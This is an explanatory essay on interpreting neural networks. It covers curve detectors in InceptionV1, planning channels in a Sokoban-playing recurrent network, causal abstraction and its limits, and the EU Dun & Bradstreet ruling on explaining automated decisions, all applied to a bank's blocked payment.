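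Another test was less tidy. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly one of the units responded to them. The images with the highest outputs were nearly all curves, but high outputs are rare. The unit is above zero in only 11% of cases, usually by very little. Weighted by the size of the output, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activity. When the researchers checked which earlier units had caused the rest, they found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had sorted as something else. They may be right, but if the unit gets the benefit of the doubt whenever it disagrees with a person, the test can hardly fail. The drawn curves are better evidence because the researchers knew exactly what was in them. (They also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the output by several standard deviations.)

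The weights show how the units work. The first layers detect edges, the next ones combine edges into lines and small curves, and the fifth layer combines those into larger curves. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each small-curve unit to each large-curve unit, with one weight for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that when both units prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in this grid form an arc, with zeros or small negative numbers around it. The large-curve unit therefore adds up small pieces of curve at the places where a larger curve would have them. Small curves that bend the opposite way get negative weights along the same arc. For a unit with another orientation, the whole pattern rotates, so one explanation covers all ten units. (The grid is slightly simplified, because it multiplies the weights of two steps and ignores a ReLU between them.)

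To check this account, the group wrote its own curve detectors. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, building up to curve detectors. The mechanism involves around 50,000 parameters. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the handmade units with the trained ones on drawn curves and found that they responded in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations. The handmade units worked less well with colours and textures.

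A handmade network that does the same job doesn't necessarily work the same way, as ARC's 22-unit network showed. The evidence is stronger here because the researchers took the design from the trained weights, layer by layer. But although the handmade units match InceptionV1's own units on drawn curves, InceptionV1 might classify photographs less well with the handmade units in their place.

Curves are also far from the network's final answer, but the units for dogs' heads are linked to it more directly. InceptionV1 has one set of units for heads facing left and a mirrored set for heads facing right, and later units respond to either. Olah reports that removing the unit for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. If the network classified a photograph correctly before the removal and misclassified it afterwards, the unit was a but-for cause of the correct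 answer, and its name is easy to understand.

In 2020 Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. The first five layers contain 1,056 units (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*). If the 80% refers to these, the group understood roughly 850 of them but only about a quarter of the other 9,000, which are closer to the decision. These are the researchers' own judgments, and they had looked at many of the early units for only a few minutes. They spent months on the ten curve detectors, although they had expected to need a week.

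### A network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box is on a target. The worker can't pull, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and an open area of at most 8 × 8 squares.

The network that plays it, called DRC(3,3), is both convolutional and recurrent. It works like an LSTM but computes its hidden state with filters that slide across the board. The hidden state is therefore a stack of grids, called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. There are 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers, and the network updates all three layers three times before every move. It has at least 1.1 million parameters, counting from the published sizes. It was trained with rewards for finishing levels and putting boxes on targets and a small penalty for each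 move, without being programmed to plan.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that the hidden state contains information about moves about 50 steps ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined how this information develops in a similar network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained probes, which are weighted sums used to predict a fact from the hidden state. A probe used the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a square to predict whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted directions usually joined up into paths from boxes to targets, and the researchers could steer the network by changing them.

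A probe can also pick up information that the network contains but doesn't use. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) instead relied on inspecting all 96 channels by hand. In 20 of them, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will be pushed in a particular direction, such as right. Another 10 do the same for the worker's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 "path channels" hold the plan. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover the period after that, so the network can store two different pushes from the same square that will happen at different times.

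As a simplified example of how a plan grows, suppose a corridor has six squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. The box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 5. First, filters that read the board activate the "right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 5, next to the target. Other filters then spread the activity by one square per round, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. After one round, squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 are active, and after two rounds the path is complete.

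If a wall blocks the path, the channel gets a negative value there. The same filters spread this value back and erase the path, which allows another route to form. When two directions are active on the same square, each reduces the other until only the stronger one stays active. The researchers tested this competition on a level with two equally good routes by setting the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active.

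### Changing the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels during play to make the worker take a different step from the one the network had chosen. They measured how often this worked across 10,000 moves.

| What the researchers edited | Worker took the new step |
|---|---|
| next step, copied to the whole board | 99.7% |
| next step, at the worker's square | 98.9% |
| planned box and worker moves | 88.1% |
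| planned box moves | 86.3% |
| planned worker moves | 53.2% |
| box moves, through a probe | 82.5% |
| worker moves, through a probe | 20.7% |

The two highest figures are the least surprising, because those channels come just before the output. The 86.3% is more informative, because it means that changing where a box is supposed to go usually changes what the worker does now. The 53.2% is lower partly because the channels for the worker's own moves matter only when the worker isn't pushing a box, and the researchers also included cases when it was.

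In another experiment, the researchers erased the values that certain channels had stored from the previous move and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. This method disrupts the network less than replacing events with averages, as TimeSHAP does, because it leaves the hidden state closer to those that occurred in training.

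The most useful experiment for our question tested why the network chooses one route over another. The mechanism suggests that it takes the route that connects first, which is usually the shorter one because activity spreads one square at a time. To separate this from the explanation an observer would give, that the network chooses a route because it is shorter, the researchers started the network with two partly finished routes in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

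So "because it was shorter" would have been a false explanation of the network's choices, although it predicts nearly all of them. An investigator at a bank could make the same mistake. If payments from new phones usually also involve large amounts, the investigator might say that the network blocks payments because they come from new phones, when it actually responds to the amounts.

Understanding the mechanism also helped the researchers improve the network's performance on large boards. On boards much larger than those in training, activity fades before the two ends of a path can meet. The original network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, but it solved them up to 25 × 25 after the researchers multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2. Larger factors could make the plan unstable.

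We can therefore explain many single moves at the intermediate length that seemed to be missing, between two comparisons and 25,100 multiplications. For example, the worker stepped down because the box's down-then-right route connected first and suppressed the alternative. An investigator could check each part of that explanation by editing the channels. Four more networks, trained separately on the same game, developed similar channels and filters for extending paths, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run.

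The explanation has gaps, however. The researchers found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. When they tried to predict the channels' values from the board and the future moves, the correlation for the box channels was 0.66, so the prediction accounted for less than half of the variation. They regard this as a lower limit, since their method was very simple. They also can't say when the network switches from one box to another. Sometimes a small change, such as moving the worker by one square, makes the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason, and these are the decisions people are most likely to want explained.

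### Mixed units and scattered features

Both groups had to deal with units that have more than one meaning. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for something these have in common, such as a shape, and concluded that there was nothing. Such units make the weights hard to interpret, because one weight between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships.

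The reverse also happens. InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, but in the next layer the network spreads this feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition*. They think it lets a network store more features than it has units, as long as the features rarely occur together.

Suppose that in a fraud network, unit A turns on when payment amounts jump, unit B turns on when the phone is new, and both turn on when the merchant is abroad. Two units then store three features, but if a customer pays an unusually large amount from a new phone at a local shop, both turn on and the later layers treat the payment as foreign. Training might discourage this arrangement because signs of fraud often occur together, but where it exists, neither unit can be correctly described by a single feature. Disabling A would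 also affect two features at once, so the experiment wouldn't show which one mattered.

One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's outputs as a combination of a few patterns from a longer list. Gorton (2024) applied it to the first five layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many patterns as units. The method separated the meanings of some mixed units. It also found curve detectors for orientations that the original ten didn't cover, which suggests that the missing detectors were already in the network, spread over other units. However, the researcher chooses the length of the list, and a different length may give different patterns.

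### Parts that take over from one another

Disabling a unit can also mislead when another unit compensates for the loss. Suppose A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(x − A), and the score is A + B. If x is 3, then A is 3, B is 0 and the score is 3. If we disable A, B rises to 3 and the score stays the same, so A looks irrelevant although it produced the entire score. This has the same structure as the example of Suzy and Billy's rocks, and Halpern's solution works here too. If we hold B at its actual value of 0 while disabling A, the score falls to 0.

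The competition between directions in the Sokoban network works in a similar way, because weakening the winning route allows another to grow. But the network's many path channels are not simply duplicates. Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored values of 37 randomly chosen path channels, 63% of the total, and this did 72% as much damage as erasing all 59. The damage would have been much smaller if most of the channels had been duplicates. The researchers say the network has several channels for each direction because the channels cover different periods, and because having them in several layers lets a plan spread across more squares before each move.

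Something similar seems to happen in image networks. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports a search for the connections that a network needs to recognise each category. The researchers scored how well the remaining connections did the original job after others were removed. A median of 5% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score. With about 13% left, the score was often higher than the full network's, with a median peak of 188% of the original. The researchers hypothesise that pathways for different categories normally hold one another back. The overlap between the circuits for two categories ranged from under 1% to over 99% of their connections.

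Andrade (2025) extracted circuits of this kind and tested them on 30 new images per category. The circuits classified 47.5% of the images correctly on average, compared with 52.3% for the whole network, so much of a network can be removed while keeping most of its accuracy. However, 5% of a million connections is still 50,000, and a list of the connections that matter doesn't show what they do, as was true of the microprocessor's transistors.

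Another approach is to shrink the network before trying to explain it. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain’s Visual Neurons Actually Work* describes how a team from Carnegie Mellon and Princeton started from a network with 60 million parameters that predicts how brain cells respond to images. They then trained a separate small network for each cell. Each small network has about 10,000 parameters, roughly as many as the Fraud Detection Handbook's CNN. A bank could do the same with its fraud model, but it would then have to use the small network for its decisions, because otherwise it would be explaining a network that hadn't blocked the payment.

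Much recent research on the inner workings of networks is about transformers. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) cover other kinds of network only where the methods are relevant, and they still describe mixed units and superposition as central obstacles.

### From curves and boxes to payments

None of the studies in this section examined a model of payments, but some of their methods would be easy to apply to one. Olah points out that the weights in a network's first layer are the easiest to interpret because we already know what the inputs mean. The Handbook's CNN has only one convolutional layer, so every weight in its filters belongs to a named input variable, and a jump detector like filter J would be easy to recognise. An analyst could go through all 100 filters in a few days. Interpretation probably becomes difficult in the next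 layer, where each of 100 units combines the results of all 100 filters.

Feedzai's GRU would be harder to explain. In the Sokoban network, every number in the hidden state corresponds to a square on the board, so the researchers could lay a channel over the board and look for a path. A GRU's hidden state is a plain list of numbers whose order has no meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues also warn that other kinds of network, including ordinary LSTMs, which are closely related to GRUs, may learn a different method from the one they found. A fraud model also offers fewer shortcuts. Once researchers understood one curve detector, they nearly understood ten, and the box channels come in matching versions for four directions, but knowing how a fraud model detects a new phone doesn't help explain how it detects a jump in amounts.

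It is harder to name what a unit detects when its inputs are payment histories. Anyone can see whether a picture contains a curve or whether a box moved left, but an investigator who looks at the twenty payment histories that most activate a unit may see a pattern that isn't there. Feedzai's experiments with fraud analysts showed that explanations can easily make people more confident without making them more accurate. The bank could better test a proposed name by generating artificial histories in which a transfer follows a settings change after one, two or ten other events, then reversing the order of the transfer and the settings change to see how the unit responds.

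A missing name isn't always a serious problem. Olah and colleagues unexpectedly found units that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other. They named these units "high-low frequency detectors" and worked out that they help to find the edges of objects against an unfocused background. Fraud models may also contain unnamed features that investigators would recognise if they saw them. Other features may have no shorter correct description than their list of weights, because they just add up twenty weak signals, such as the hour, the shop's usual prices and the time since the last login, each of which makes fraud slightly more likely.

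Fraud also changes over time, because criminals adapt to whatever the bank blocks. A bank that retrains its network every few months may have to explain it again from the start each time, whereas months of work on ten curve detectors remain useful because curves don't change. The similarity of the five Sokoban networks offers only some hope that the same features would return after retraining, because those networks all learned the same unchanging game. Retraining matters less for the customer, because one particular version of the network blocked her payment, and an explanation of that version stays correct as long as the bank keeps a copy.

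Researchers could also use the approach of the Sokoban experiments to study the account takeover in Sequence B, where TimeSHAP attributed more than half of the score to the settings change. They could train a probe to detect from the GRU's hidden state whether the settings changed within the last five events. Just before the last payment, they could edit the hidden state so that the probe no longer detects the change, keep everything else the same, and run the network to the end. If the score dropped below the threshold, the bank could say that it blocked the payment because the hidden state still contained information about the settings change. To make sure that the edit removed only this information, the researchers would have to make the same edit in accounts with no recent settings change, where the scores should stay about the same.

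## A proof about matching networks to simpler causal models

The experiment proposed for Sequence B tests a simple causal explanation, in which a settings change leaves a trace in the hidden state and the trace raises the score. *Causal abstraction* is the general theory behind such tests. It treats an explanation as a causal model with a few variables instead of thousands, and researchers check whether the network responds to interventions as the simpler model predicts. A proof published in July 2025 shows that almost any explanation can pass this test if researchers have enough freedom in how they match it to the network, so passing alone may not be strong evidence.

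### The hand-worked network as a rule

A natural summary of the hand-worked CNN is "block if there is a jump in amounts and a run of new-device payments". This is a causal model with two yes-or-no variables, Jump and Run. We can match Jump to the number that pooling keeps from filter J, and Run to the number it keeps from filter D, where "yes" means the number is above zero.

The main test of such a match is the *interchange intervention*. We run the network on one customer's payments, replace an internal number with the value it had for another customer, and compute the rest of the network from there. Then we make the corresponding swap in the simpler model and check whether the two decisions agree.

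Our customer's pooled values are 3 and 0.5, and her score is 2.5. Suppose another customer, Ben, always spends the same amount from his old phone, so both of his values are 0. If we replace either of her values with his, her score falls to −0.5 and the payment goes through, as the simple model predicts.

One of Carla's payments exceeds the one before it by 6, and she also made two payments in a row from a new phone. Her values are 5 and 0.5, so the bank blocks her payment, as the simple model predicts. If we replace her device value with Ben's, the score is 5 + 0 − 3.5 = 1.5 and the bank still blocks the payment, but the simple model predicts no block without a run. The model therefore gets this swap wrong, even though it predicts all three customers' actual decisions correctly. It correctly predicts ten of the 12 possible swaps among the three customers. This share, here 83%, is the *interchange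 intervention accuracy*.

The simple model has two faults. A rise in amount of more than 4.5 is enough for a block without any new device, which is what happened with Carla. And when there is a device run, a rise between 1 and 1.5 activates filter J but is too small for a block. A rise of 1.3, for example, gives 0.3 + 3 − 3.5 = −0.2. The corrected rule is to block the payment if

- some amount exceeds the one before it by more than 4.5, or
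- some amount exceeds the one before it by more than 1.5, and two payments in a row came from a new device.

This rule passes every possible swap, because the score depends only on the two pooled values and the rule divides those values exactly where the score crosses zero. It also gives the right decision for every payment history, including all 32 combinations of resets, whereas the exact formula got only 27 of those right. The rule gives our customer a complete explanation that she could follow. Her largest rise was 4, so the bank blocked her payment because of both that rise and the run of new-device payments.

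Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general requirement as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the simpler model and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates i into an intervention on the simpler model, and τ translates the network's numbers into values of the simpler model's variables. Under this equation, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its numbers, or translate the intervention and run the simpler model with it.

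### Features spread over several units

In the hand-worked network, each feature has its own number, but trained networks usually mix features across units. Suppose one unit holds u = jump + run and another holds v = jump − run. Swapping u between customers would change both features. But (u + v)/2 is the jump and (u − v)/2 is the run, so we can convert the two units' values into these numbers, swap only the jump, and convert back before the network continues.

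Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call such a conversion an *alignment map*. It has to be reversible so that the network can continue from the changed numbers. Researchers usually use software to find the map. One method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the map until as many interchange tests as possible succeed. The original version allows only linear maps, essentially rotations, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

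### What happens without a limit

Sutter and colleagues proved that, if any reversible map is allowed, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves the same task, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, which is true of amounts in whole cents.
- Different inputs always produce different numbers in every layer, so the network loses no information about the input.
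- For each layer and each possible output, some setting of the layer's numbers leads to that output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right output for every input.

The proof applies even to implausible causal models of a fraud network. In one such model, the variable E is whether the customer's first payment was an even number of cents. The variable F has the same value as E for histories that the network blocks and the opposite value for histories that it approves. The model blocks a payment if E and F are equal, so it reproduces every decision the network makes. It also predicts that changing E alone reverses the decision. If the network meets the conditions, there is an alignment map under which the results of the swaps match this model's predictions exactly.

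The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Since no two histories produce the same numbers in a layer, those numbers identify the history. The map replaces them with a new list in which each entry alone identifies the history. One entry is then enough to look up E, and another to look up F.

After a swap, the list contains entries that point to different histories. No actual history produces such a mixture, so the map can be defined to convert it back into any setting of the layer from which the rest of the network produces the output the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees infinitely many such settings, so each mixture can have its own and the map stays reversible. The map therefore contains the whole algorithm as a huge lookup table, and the network contributes little more than the ability to produce each output.

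The proof doesn't apply to the hand-worked network, because that network doesn't meet the second condition. If we add one cent to each of the customer's five amounts, filter J gives the same results, since it uses only the differences between them. Every number after the inputs stays the same, but E changes from even to odd or from odd to even. No map can recover E from those numbers, so the absurd model doesn't match the network.

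Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU and narrow layers can lose information. They found no two inputs that produced the same internal numbers in the small networks they tested, and they proved that transformers with random starting weights almost surely lose no information, ignoring rounding. The proof may not hold for the Fraud Detection Handbook's CNN, which discards most of its filter results in the pooling step. Feedzai's GRU has no ReLU or pooling, so it probably comes closer to meeting the proof's condition that no information is lost.

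### Perfect matches with untrained networks

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also searched for maps with software. In their first task, a network receives four objects and must decide whether the first two match each other and the last two do too, or neither pair matches. They trained a small network with three layers of 16 units, which got over 99% of cases right. With linear maps, two plausible algorithms matched the early layers well but the third layer much less well. An earlier study had found the same pattern, which seems to show where in the network the computation happens. With flexible non-linear maps, the pattern disappeared and the algorithms matched every layer almost perfectly.

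They then tried the same thing on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most flexible map still reached over 80%.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks a name accordingly. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. (The proof doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task.)

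An untrained network has no method for identifying recipients, so a perfect score can't be evidence that it uses one. The software that searched for the map had effectively learned the task instead. More generally, a test supports an explanation only if the explanation could have failed it. If "jump and run" and "even number of cents" both pass, the test gives the bank no reason to prefer the sensible one.

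One algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed at around 50% accuracy with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small. In their reply, Geiger and colleagues stress how hard it was to find the required maps, but that is much more true of this algorithm than of the others, for which the matches were near-perfect.

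None of these networks was convolutional or recurrent, and the results don't affect every kind of explanation. Researchers can change an input and rerun the network without an alignment map. Even under the absurd model, a first payment one cent larger would usually have made no difference, because F would have changed along with E. So the proof doesn't affect the customer's question about what would have let her payment through. It affects her question about the internal steps, but only when researchers have to search for a map. The findings about curve detectors and the Sokoban network rest mainly on individual units and channels, which the researchers could inspect without one.

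### Several mechanisms for one network

Even without lookup tables, more than one explanation may fit. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* (Maxime Méloux and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different parts of a network. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), Sun and Toneva describe the result as a many-to-many relation between algorithms and circuits, the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. The result holds whether researchers start from an algorithm and look for it in the network, or start from a circuit and look for an algorithm that describes it.

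Geiger and colleagues give a small example using the same task with two pairs of objects. One part of a circuit records whether the first pair matches. Another part computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. Nothing in the circuit records whether the second pair matches, but we can work that out from the other two values. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is yes, the second pair must match too. A suitable reversible map therefore makes the circuit count as one that checks each pair separately and then compares the results, even though the circuit as first described has no separate step for checking the second pair.

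The two explanations would lead a bank to write different letters. An investigator might write that the network first flagged the customer's device as suspicious and then factored in the amounts, when it had combined everything in one step. The decision and the inputs that could have changed it would be the same, but the description of the steps would be wrong, or at least not the only one possible.

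Sun and Toneva avoid the choice by testing whether two networks work in the same way without specifying what that way is. They produce variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether one network's internal numbers are as similar to the other network's as to those of its own variants. On the task of naming the recipient, average agreement was 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models and 0.13 between them. A bank that retrains its fraud model could use such a test to see whether an old explanation is likely to apply to the new model, but it would need that explanation first.

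### Limiting the map

The most direct reply to the proof is to allow only simple maps. A good reason to prefer linear ones is that the next layer begins by computing weighted sums, so it can easily use any feature that a weighted sum can extract. The experiments also give some support. As the largest Pythia model learned to name recipients, accuracy with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while accuracy with the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start.

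Sutter and colleagues find this pattern suggestive but say they can't formally justify the preference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Linear maps may also miss real mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude. If a bank's GRU stored the order of a customer's logins and transfers this way, a search limited to linear maps would probably miss it.

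Limiting the map makes the test worth running on a single blocked payment, because a wrong explanation can then fail it. The strictest limit is to use no map, as in the hand-worked network, where the rule refers to two numbers that anyone can find in the record. With a linear map, the bank would have to fix the map before looking at the disputed payment. Otherwise it could adjust the map until it got the explanation it wanted. If no simple map works, the bank has learned only that its proposed explanation doesn't fit in that form.

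### Requiring the match to hold on new payments

A lookup table doesn't work for inputs it doesn't contain. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. They conclude that a match should hold on new data before anyone treats it as an explanation. However, their maps did generalise well to new examples of the kind they had been fitted to.

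Geiger and colleagues use this point to defend causal abstraction. They accept the proof's implication that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map lets an engineer control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do in cases we haven't seen, and a contrived match doesn't help us predict that. If the variables correspond to something the network itself uses, the match should also hold for new inputs. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

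They make an exception for someone who wants to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time. In that case, they write, it is hard to imagine how one could demand more than a match of this kind. Explaining a blocked payment looks like such a case, since it involves one decision by one network, and retraining may replace that network next month.

I don't think the exception helps the bank. When the customer asks why her payment was blocked, she is already asking about payments she didn't make, such as the same payment from her old phone. If the explanation is right only about the histories used to find it, it may be wrong about those payments. A match by itself would also be of little use to her. In the absurd model, an engineer could reverse the block by inserting another customer's E, but she could not have made that kind of change by paying differently.

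The bank could apply the requirement to her directly. It could find the map using other customers, leave her history out, and then swap values between her run and those of several thousand others. This would give an accuracy for her payment alone. In the small example with Ben and Carla, all eight swaps that involve our customer come out as the simple model predicts, and both failures are between the other two. So a model that is wrong in general can still be right about her, at least when compared with those two customers. (A customer whose largest rise was 1.3 would expose the other fault.)

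### Saying where the match holds

An accuracy of 83% can mean that an explanation is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for most payments and useless for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method for telling these apart:

1. Keep only the inputs for which the network gives the right answer.
2. Find the best available match between the simpler model and the network.
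3. Link two inputs if every swap between them, in both directions, comes out as predicted. Then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to recognise which new inputs belong to which group.

In their first test, they trained a small language model to compute "(A and B) or C". Our rule for the hand-worked network has the same form, with "rise above 1.5" as A, "device run" as B and "rise above 4.5" as C. They matched the final answer to a place partway through the network and got an accuracy of about 78%. When they grouped the inputs, they found that the match worked when "A and B" was false. In that case the final answer is C, so that place in the network held C and not the whole answer. By repeating the procedure, they recovered the intermediate steps and concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C", not "(A or C) and (B or C)", which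 always gives the same answer. Restricted maps can therefore sometimes distinguish between mechanisms that no comparison of inputs and outputs could separate.

Another test used a language model that reads ten statements about who did what and then answers a question about one of them. The proposed explanation was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position. Only 24% of the pairs of inputs were linked, but the explanation worked well for the first three statements and the last one. A classifier using the model's internal features could pick out new inputs for which the explanation passed 98% of the tests.

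High accuracy within a group can also be weak evidence for an explanation. In a third test, on the languages spoken in different cities, overall accuracy was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within groups of almost entirely English-speaking or almost entirely Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping English for English should change nothing, so the tests within these groups show little about whether the network stores the language in the place the explanation specifies. A bank testing the role of the phone would have the same problem if it grouped together only payments from new phones.

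An average also depends on which swaps one tries. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends stating this choice in advance, because an explanation that holds when a few internal variables are swapped at a time may fail when half of them are swapped together. By his simplest formula for error margins, a bank would need about 18,400 randomly chosen swaps to measure the accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Even if the result was 99%, the explanation could still fail for the customer's payment.

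Li and colleagues' method comes closer to what our customer needs, because the bank could check whether her payment belongs to a well-explained group and say so if it doesn't. But whether an input belongs in a group depends on the other inputs in it. The customer is linked to both Ben and Carla, who aren't linked to each other, so a strict grouping would put her with only one of them. Someone also has to propose an explanation before the method can be used, and Li and colleagues tested it mostly on explanations with a single variable.

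The first step causes a more serious problem. It removes inputs that the network gets wrong, to avoid confusing a bad explanation with a bad network. If getting a payment right means catching fraud or approving an honest payment, this step removes every honest payment that the bank blocked, including our customer's. To avoid this, the bank would have to keep a payment whenever the network and the simpler model agree on the decision, whether or not the decision was fair to the customer.

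## The Dun and Bradstreet judgment and what a customer must be told

A bank in the EU may have a legal duty to explain a blocked payment to a customer who asks. The leading ruling on such duties is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, issued on 27 February 2025 by the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for the courts of all member states. The case concerned a credit score and did not depend on the use of a neural network. But the judges had to decide whether a formula or a description of every step counts as an explanation, and a bank that uses a neural network faces the same question.

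### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK in the judgment, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. It refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that rates people's creditworthiness, had found hers insufficient.

CK wanted to know how the company had reached that result. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this wasn't enough for her to understand her score. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court.

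That court noticed that the explanation didn't even fit the decision. The information CK had received showed very good credit standing, but the operator had turned her down for lack of it. The court appointed an expert, who said that she needed at least the data about her that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her check all this, the company should also hand over a list of the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers. (The expert's list suggests a table of points that somebody adds up, which is much simpler than a network.)

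The Vienna court asked the CJEU what makes an explanation "meaningful", whether CK must be able to check that it is accurate, and what happens if it contains trade secrets or other people's data. The CJEU answers such questions about EU law, but the Vienna court still has to decide the dispute.

### Why a formula is not enough

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) compared translations of the word "meaningful". The Dutch version uses a word meaning "useful", the Romanian "relevant" and the Polish "important", while the English and German words can also mean "intelligible". The court held that all these meanings apply together.

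The CJEU argued mainly from the purpose of the information, which is to let people use their Article 22 rights to contest an automated decision and give their point of view. They can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The court therefore recognised a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

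This rules out answering our customer with the complete record, and probably also with the exact formula for a single payment, which for a real network has dozens of coefficients. The judges also held that complexity does not relieve a company of the duty to explain, so a bank can't excuse itself by saying that its network is too complicated.

The explanation must cover what was "actually applied", so if Dun & Bradstreet's real calculation gave a different result from the one it described to CK, the company has to explain how it arrived at the real one. A bank would have the same duty if it gave its customer a plausible explanation about her new phone when the network had responded to something else. The Sokoban network's apparent preference for shorter routes was a similarly plausible but wrong explanation.

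The judges suggested that, in a case like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, presents this information as required in every explanation. The judgment doesn't go that far, and the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions only that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

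The suggestion is practical for networks because a bank only has to rerun the network on changed inputs. An attribution such as a Shapley value is not a substitute, because it assigns each input a share of the output and does not show whether different inputs would have changed the decision.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally excluded access to information when disclosing it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion, because the interests have to be weighed in each case. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The company's interest in secrecy counts, but it should not leave the person with no information at all.

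*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* calls this a first step, because consumers still can't demand the weights directly. The arrangement does suit neural networks, since the customer would get only the bank's short explanation, while an authority with technical staff could receive the network, rerun the payment and check that the explanation is true. The complete record would help the authority do this.

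A bank's blocking threshold could well count as a trade secret, since it loses much of its value once criminals know it. The EU defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect.

### Whether a blocked payment is covered

The right that CK relied on applies to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal effects for a person or affect her "similarly significantly". When a network blocks a payment within a fraction of a second, the decision meets the first condition. If an employee reviews the payment before the bank refuses it, whether the decision still meets that condition depends on how much the network's score influences the employee.

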